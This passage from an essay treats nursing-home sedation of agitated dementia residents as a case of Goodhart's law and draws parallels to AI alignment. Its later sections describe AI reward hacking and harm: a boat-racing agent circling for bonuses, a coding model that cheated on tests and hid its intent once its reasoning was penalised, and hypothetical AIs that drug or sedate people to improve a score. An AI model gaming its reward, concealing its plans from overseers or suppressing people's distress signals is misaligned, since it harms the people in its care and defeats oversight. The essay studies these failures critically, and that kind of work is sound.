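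With these changes, the argument predicts a tendency, and the record shows one with many exceptions. In the English care homes described earlier, 40% of residents had clinically significant agitation and 17% were prescribed an antipsychotic. Even if every prescription went to an agitated resident, more than half of the agitated residents had none, though some will have taken other sedatives. Treatment also depended partly on the home. Human Rights Watch cites a study in which new residents were 1.4 times as likely to receive an antipsychotic if they entered a home that prescribed heavily, after adjustment for differences between patients. Hiding distress was therefore not inevitable, since similar people with similar symptoms got different treatment.

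### Quiet and the published rate

Staff, doctors and families in these homes took a quiet ward as a sign that residents were comfortable. CMS took a low published antipsychotic rate as a sign that homes were treating residents properly. Each measure should have been a check on the other, because a home that sedated its residents would have a quiet ward but a high antipsychotic rate.

In practice a home could do well on both without helping anyone. The table shows the home's options for the woman with the painful hip under the formula that CMS used until January 2026. She is screaming and takes no antipsychotic.

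| What the home does | Is the ward quieter? | Does she raise the published rate? | Her distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats her hip pain | Yes | No | Eases |
| Gives her quetiapine | Yes | Yes | May continue |
| Gives her quetiapine and records schizophrenia | Yes | No | May continue |
| Gives her a sedating anticonvulsant | Yes | No | May continue |
| Discharges her | Yes | No | Continues elsewhere |

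Only the second option looks worse than good care on either proxy. CMS's new formula catches many false diagnoses, but it doesn't address anticonvulsants or discharges. Adding a second measure helps less if the agent can satisfy both with the same trick.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it to control something. Goodhart's law is now usually quoted as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The paper doesn't discuss nursing homes, but all four apply to them.

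The simplest kind is regressional. A measure equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who selects the highest scores also selects large errors. Suppose a family looks for the quietest ward, and half of the variation in quiet comes from residents' comfort and half from unrelated things, such as thick carpets. If both follow bell curves, a ward that scores 10 points above average for quiet has an expected comfort score only 5 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this. The effect is fairly harmless, because the quieter ward is still probably the more comfortable one.

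In the extremal variant, the measure works in the ordinary range but fails outside it. Among residents who are awake and undrugged, less screaming probably means less pain. If nobody on a ward makes a sound all day, comfort is no longer the most likely explanation. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, calls this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply, often without warning.

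Sedation fits the causal variant best. Pain makes the woman scream only if she is alert enough, so her alertness is a link in the chain between her distress and the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call acting on such a link "intermediary intervention". In their simple model, the person in charge fixes the link at some value, which disconnects the measure from the goal, so the measure can improve while the goal stays where it was. An antipsychotic usually only weakens the connection, since a drowsy woman may still moan when staff turn her. A nurse can sedate the woman in good faith if she thinks of the screaming as the problem.

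False diagnoses are an example of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, in which somebody with different aims responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill. The effect occurs when a regulator creates an incentive and an agent earns it by changing something the regulator had treated as fixed. CMS had good reason to treat the number of old people with schizophrenia as roughly fixed, because the illness rarely begins late in life. After it tied the antipsychotic rate to the star ratings, some homes increased the recorded number by falsely diagnosing residents.

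The two failures need different remedies. Auditing diagnoses can correct the published rate, but it won't make a nurse check for a sore hip. Teaching nurses about pain might help the woman with the sore hip, but it won't stop a company from holding seminars on how to add schizophrenia to a chart.

Invoking Goodhart's law can also make the problem sound worse than it was. About three-quarters of the reported fall in antipsychotic use was probably real, so the measure kept much of its value under pressure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) helps to explain why. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. Harm becomes possible when very large gaps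 are too frequent, even if they are still rare.

The false diagnoses roughly followed that pattern. The gap was probably small in most homes, but in about a hundred it was large enough to mislead a family that chose the home with the lowest rate.

### Machines that respond to signs of distress

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) worried about this kind of failure before any machine could cause it on a large scale. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines programmers who tell a powerful AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. In the account by IEET, a technology think tank, the AI could instead paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, mentions that the AI could also alter people's brain chemistry.

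Paralysing a person's face is wrong because it hides how she feels, whereas giving her a chemical to make her happy is wrong because she might feel happy while nothing in her life improves. An antipsychotic that only slows a resident is like the paralysis. One that dulls her terror is more like the chemical, and it may be the best available treatment if her terror has no cause that staff can remove.

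More recent proposals would have a machine learn directly from signs of feeling. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a high score. David Silver, a leading researcher in the field, suggested on a podcast that an AI whose overall goal was human well-being could detect people's "distress signals" and change its behavior when it upset them. He added that making this safe would take a lot of research.

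Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that such an AI could also raise its score by forcing or altering people so that they gave fewer distress signals. In one of his examples, a user asks an AI to improve her fitness, and its score depends partly on how long she sleeps, so it could raise its score by drugging her. Byrnes is writing about future systems, but nursing homes have already done what he fears, by much simpler means, when they sedated agitated residents with dementia.

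Byrnes accepts that developers can go on catching ordinary failures for some time by watching what the system does, changing the reward and trying again. That works when the failure is obvious. In 2016 an OpenAI researcher rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it left the course to circle a harbour collecting bonuses, as Christian (2025) describes in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*. Anyone could see that the boat wasn't racing. But if a machine hid a resident's distress, the result would look like a success, so nobody would know there was anything to correct.

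Byrnes also considers rewarding an AI only for short-term results, which might stop it from making dangerous long-range plans. The use of sedatives in nursing homes suggests a drawback he doesn't discuss. A sedative looks excellent over one evening, but the pneumonia and the lost ability to walk come later. An agent judged each evening would have no reason to avoid them.

A case from 2025 shows that a model can learn to hide signs of a problem. OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks and scored it by whether its code passed tests. It sometimes earned the score without solving the problem, for instance by making the program quit before the tests could fail it. The model wrote out its reasoning as it worked, and this reasoning often included its plan to cheat. The researchers then penalised it for writing such plans. This prevented some cheating, but with enough training the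 model still cheated and stopped writing down its intention to do so.

That experiment shows that penalizing a visible sign can remove the sign and leave what it revealed in place, even when the people applying the penalty are watching for this outcome. It does not show that a care robot would sedate anyone, since nobody suffered in the experiment and the sign that disappeared was the model's own reasoning rather than another person's cry.

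Software could lead to similar sedation in a nursing home without dispensing drugs itself. For example, it might detect shouting, advise staff on how to respond, and learn from whether the shouting stops. If evening sedatives stop the shouting more reliably than a search for pain does, the software will learn to suggest calling the doctor to request them. Chatbots raise a related problem because many learn from people who compare two answers and choose the better one. They can see a lonely user thank the chatbot and end the conversation, but not whether he then felt any less lonely.

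Writers have mostly discussed AI separately from antipsychotics in dementia care. Christian comes closer than most to connecting the two. He links research on making AI follow human values with the care of old people, and notes that a group of Minnesota nursing homes began to introduce robots for residents with dementia in 2022. He warns that a machine can satisfy people's immediate wants while leaving them less able to look after themselves or one another. But he doesn't mention sedation, the best-documented example of institutional care going wrong in this way.

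### Proposals for artificial empathy

Some researchers think the remedy is a machine that shares other people's feelings. *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023) proposes a route to artificial empathy. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist on the team, explains part of the reasoning in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from his university. Human sociopaths can learn to recognise emotions and reply sympathetically without caring about anybody, and a chatbot trained to sound kind may be no different. Damasio wants an AI to act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself."

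In the design that he and Kingson Man published in 2019, the machine regulates internal quantities that stand for its own health to keep them in balance. Harmful actions upset the balance and good ones restore it. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) points out that a machine can keep a quantity in balance without feeling anything. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, and few people think it feels hungry. *Artificial consciousness* describes a different approach by the roboticist Minoru Asada, who gave a robot a simulated pain system so that it could "catch" others' pain.

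Even if such a machine works and really is worse off when somebody near it suffers, it still has to detect the suffering. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses simulated agents, one of which keeps up its energy by eating. In a simulation, a programmer can connect one agent directly to another's energy level. A machine at a woman's bedside would have no direct connection to the pain in her hip and would have to rely on her face, voice and movements. If her screams upset the machine's balance, a sedative that quieted her would restore it as well as a painkiller would, even if she were still in pain.

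Shared feeling could therefore give a machine a reason to act without giving it any knowledge of which action helps. It might even make the machine more inclined to hide the signs of distress. Psychologists distinguish between concern for a suffering person and discomfort at watching them suffer, and someone who feels mainly discomfort can end it by leaving the room. A machine built on shared distress would need to care about the distress itself rather than its visible signs, and nobody has shown how to build one that does.

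### How the cases differ

The aides, nurses, doctors, pharmacists, owners and drug companies involved in nursing homes each wanted something different, and sedation suited most of them. No one person was searching for the easiest way to stop the shouting, which weakens the analogy with an AI that maximises one score. It also makes the history more worrying, because sedation hid residents' distress even though nobody had set out to hide it. A program that tried thousands of responses and kept the ones that stopped the shouting would probably find sedation much faster than the homes did.

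Residents also had some protection because many people were involved and any of those people could object, as occasionally someone did. If a company installed the same software in a thousand homes, the same mistake could occur in all of them, with no second opinion unless someone deliberately arranged one.

Another difference is that many staff believed the drugs were treatment. The homes' main trade association told Human Rights Watch that its greatest difficulty was the belief among clinicians, nurses and families that behaviour in dementia is abnormal and that medicines work for it. If sincere error explains most of the prescribing, rewards explain less of it, and education should have reduced it more than it did. State training requirements lowered antipsychotic use by only about half a percentage point. The mistaken belief and the rewards probably reinforced each other, since people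 seldom re-examine a belief that makes their work easier. An AI may have no such beliefs, in which case changing its reward could change its behaviour faster than training changed the staff's.

The drugs also brought some people relief. In Devanand's trial, many patients who had responded to risperidone relapsed without it. A rule that an AI must never help calm anyone with drugs would have left those patients in distress. Nursing homes were wrong to accept quiet as proof of relief, but an AI that refused every sedative could make the opposite mistake of assuming that drugs only hide suffering.

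### What the caregivers' empathy did

The use of chemical restraint in nursing homes suggests that shared feeling is not enough to prevent sedation. Human caregivers have bodies that can be hurt, and most people find it hard to listen to someone cry. Designers of empathic machines hope to build these same traits, but nursing homes sedated agitated residents even though their staff already had them.

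On a pessimistic reading, this history shows that staff's feelings about a patient's distress make little difference to how they respond. A Kansas nursing director told Human Rights Watch about a woman who used to stand at the nurses' station sobbing. The staff could hardly have missed her distress, but they sent her to a psychiatric unit without looking for the cause. Within a year, the director said, she was "gone", stiff and unable to walk or talk. Hannah Flamm, who worked on the investigation, told The Independent that staff often justify the drugs because they see urgent expressions of pain or distress as disruptive behaviour. Staff who hear a scream as misbehaviour may feel annoyed rather than sorry. Others may have felt sorry and asked for the drug for that reason.

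The episode can also be read more hopefully, because some staff behaved differently: the nurse who explained to a 102-year-old woman what was happening, whoever first tried a cup instead of the shower, and the nurse who bought the motion-activated lights. The Kansas director came to think that watching a resident decline on antipsychotics was sadder than watching dementia run its course, and she led the effort to cut the drugs' use.

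The inspectors and interviewers didn't measure anybody's empathy, so we can't know whether these people felt more than their colleagues. They may have had more time, known the resident longer or been more stubborn. In each account, somebody paid attention to one particular person and tried something to see if it helped. Empathy may well have been the reason they bothered. If so, it is worth having in a caregiver of any kind, but it helped because they knew the resident and were free to act on what they knew.

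Some staff were concerned but not free to act on it. A home in Texas gave antipsychotics to Walter L., who was 81, without his or his wife's knowledge. His wife says she once leaned him against a wall and found him in the same place three hours later. She learned about the drugs only because a nurse told her privately, and he came off them after he moved to another home.
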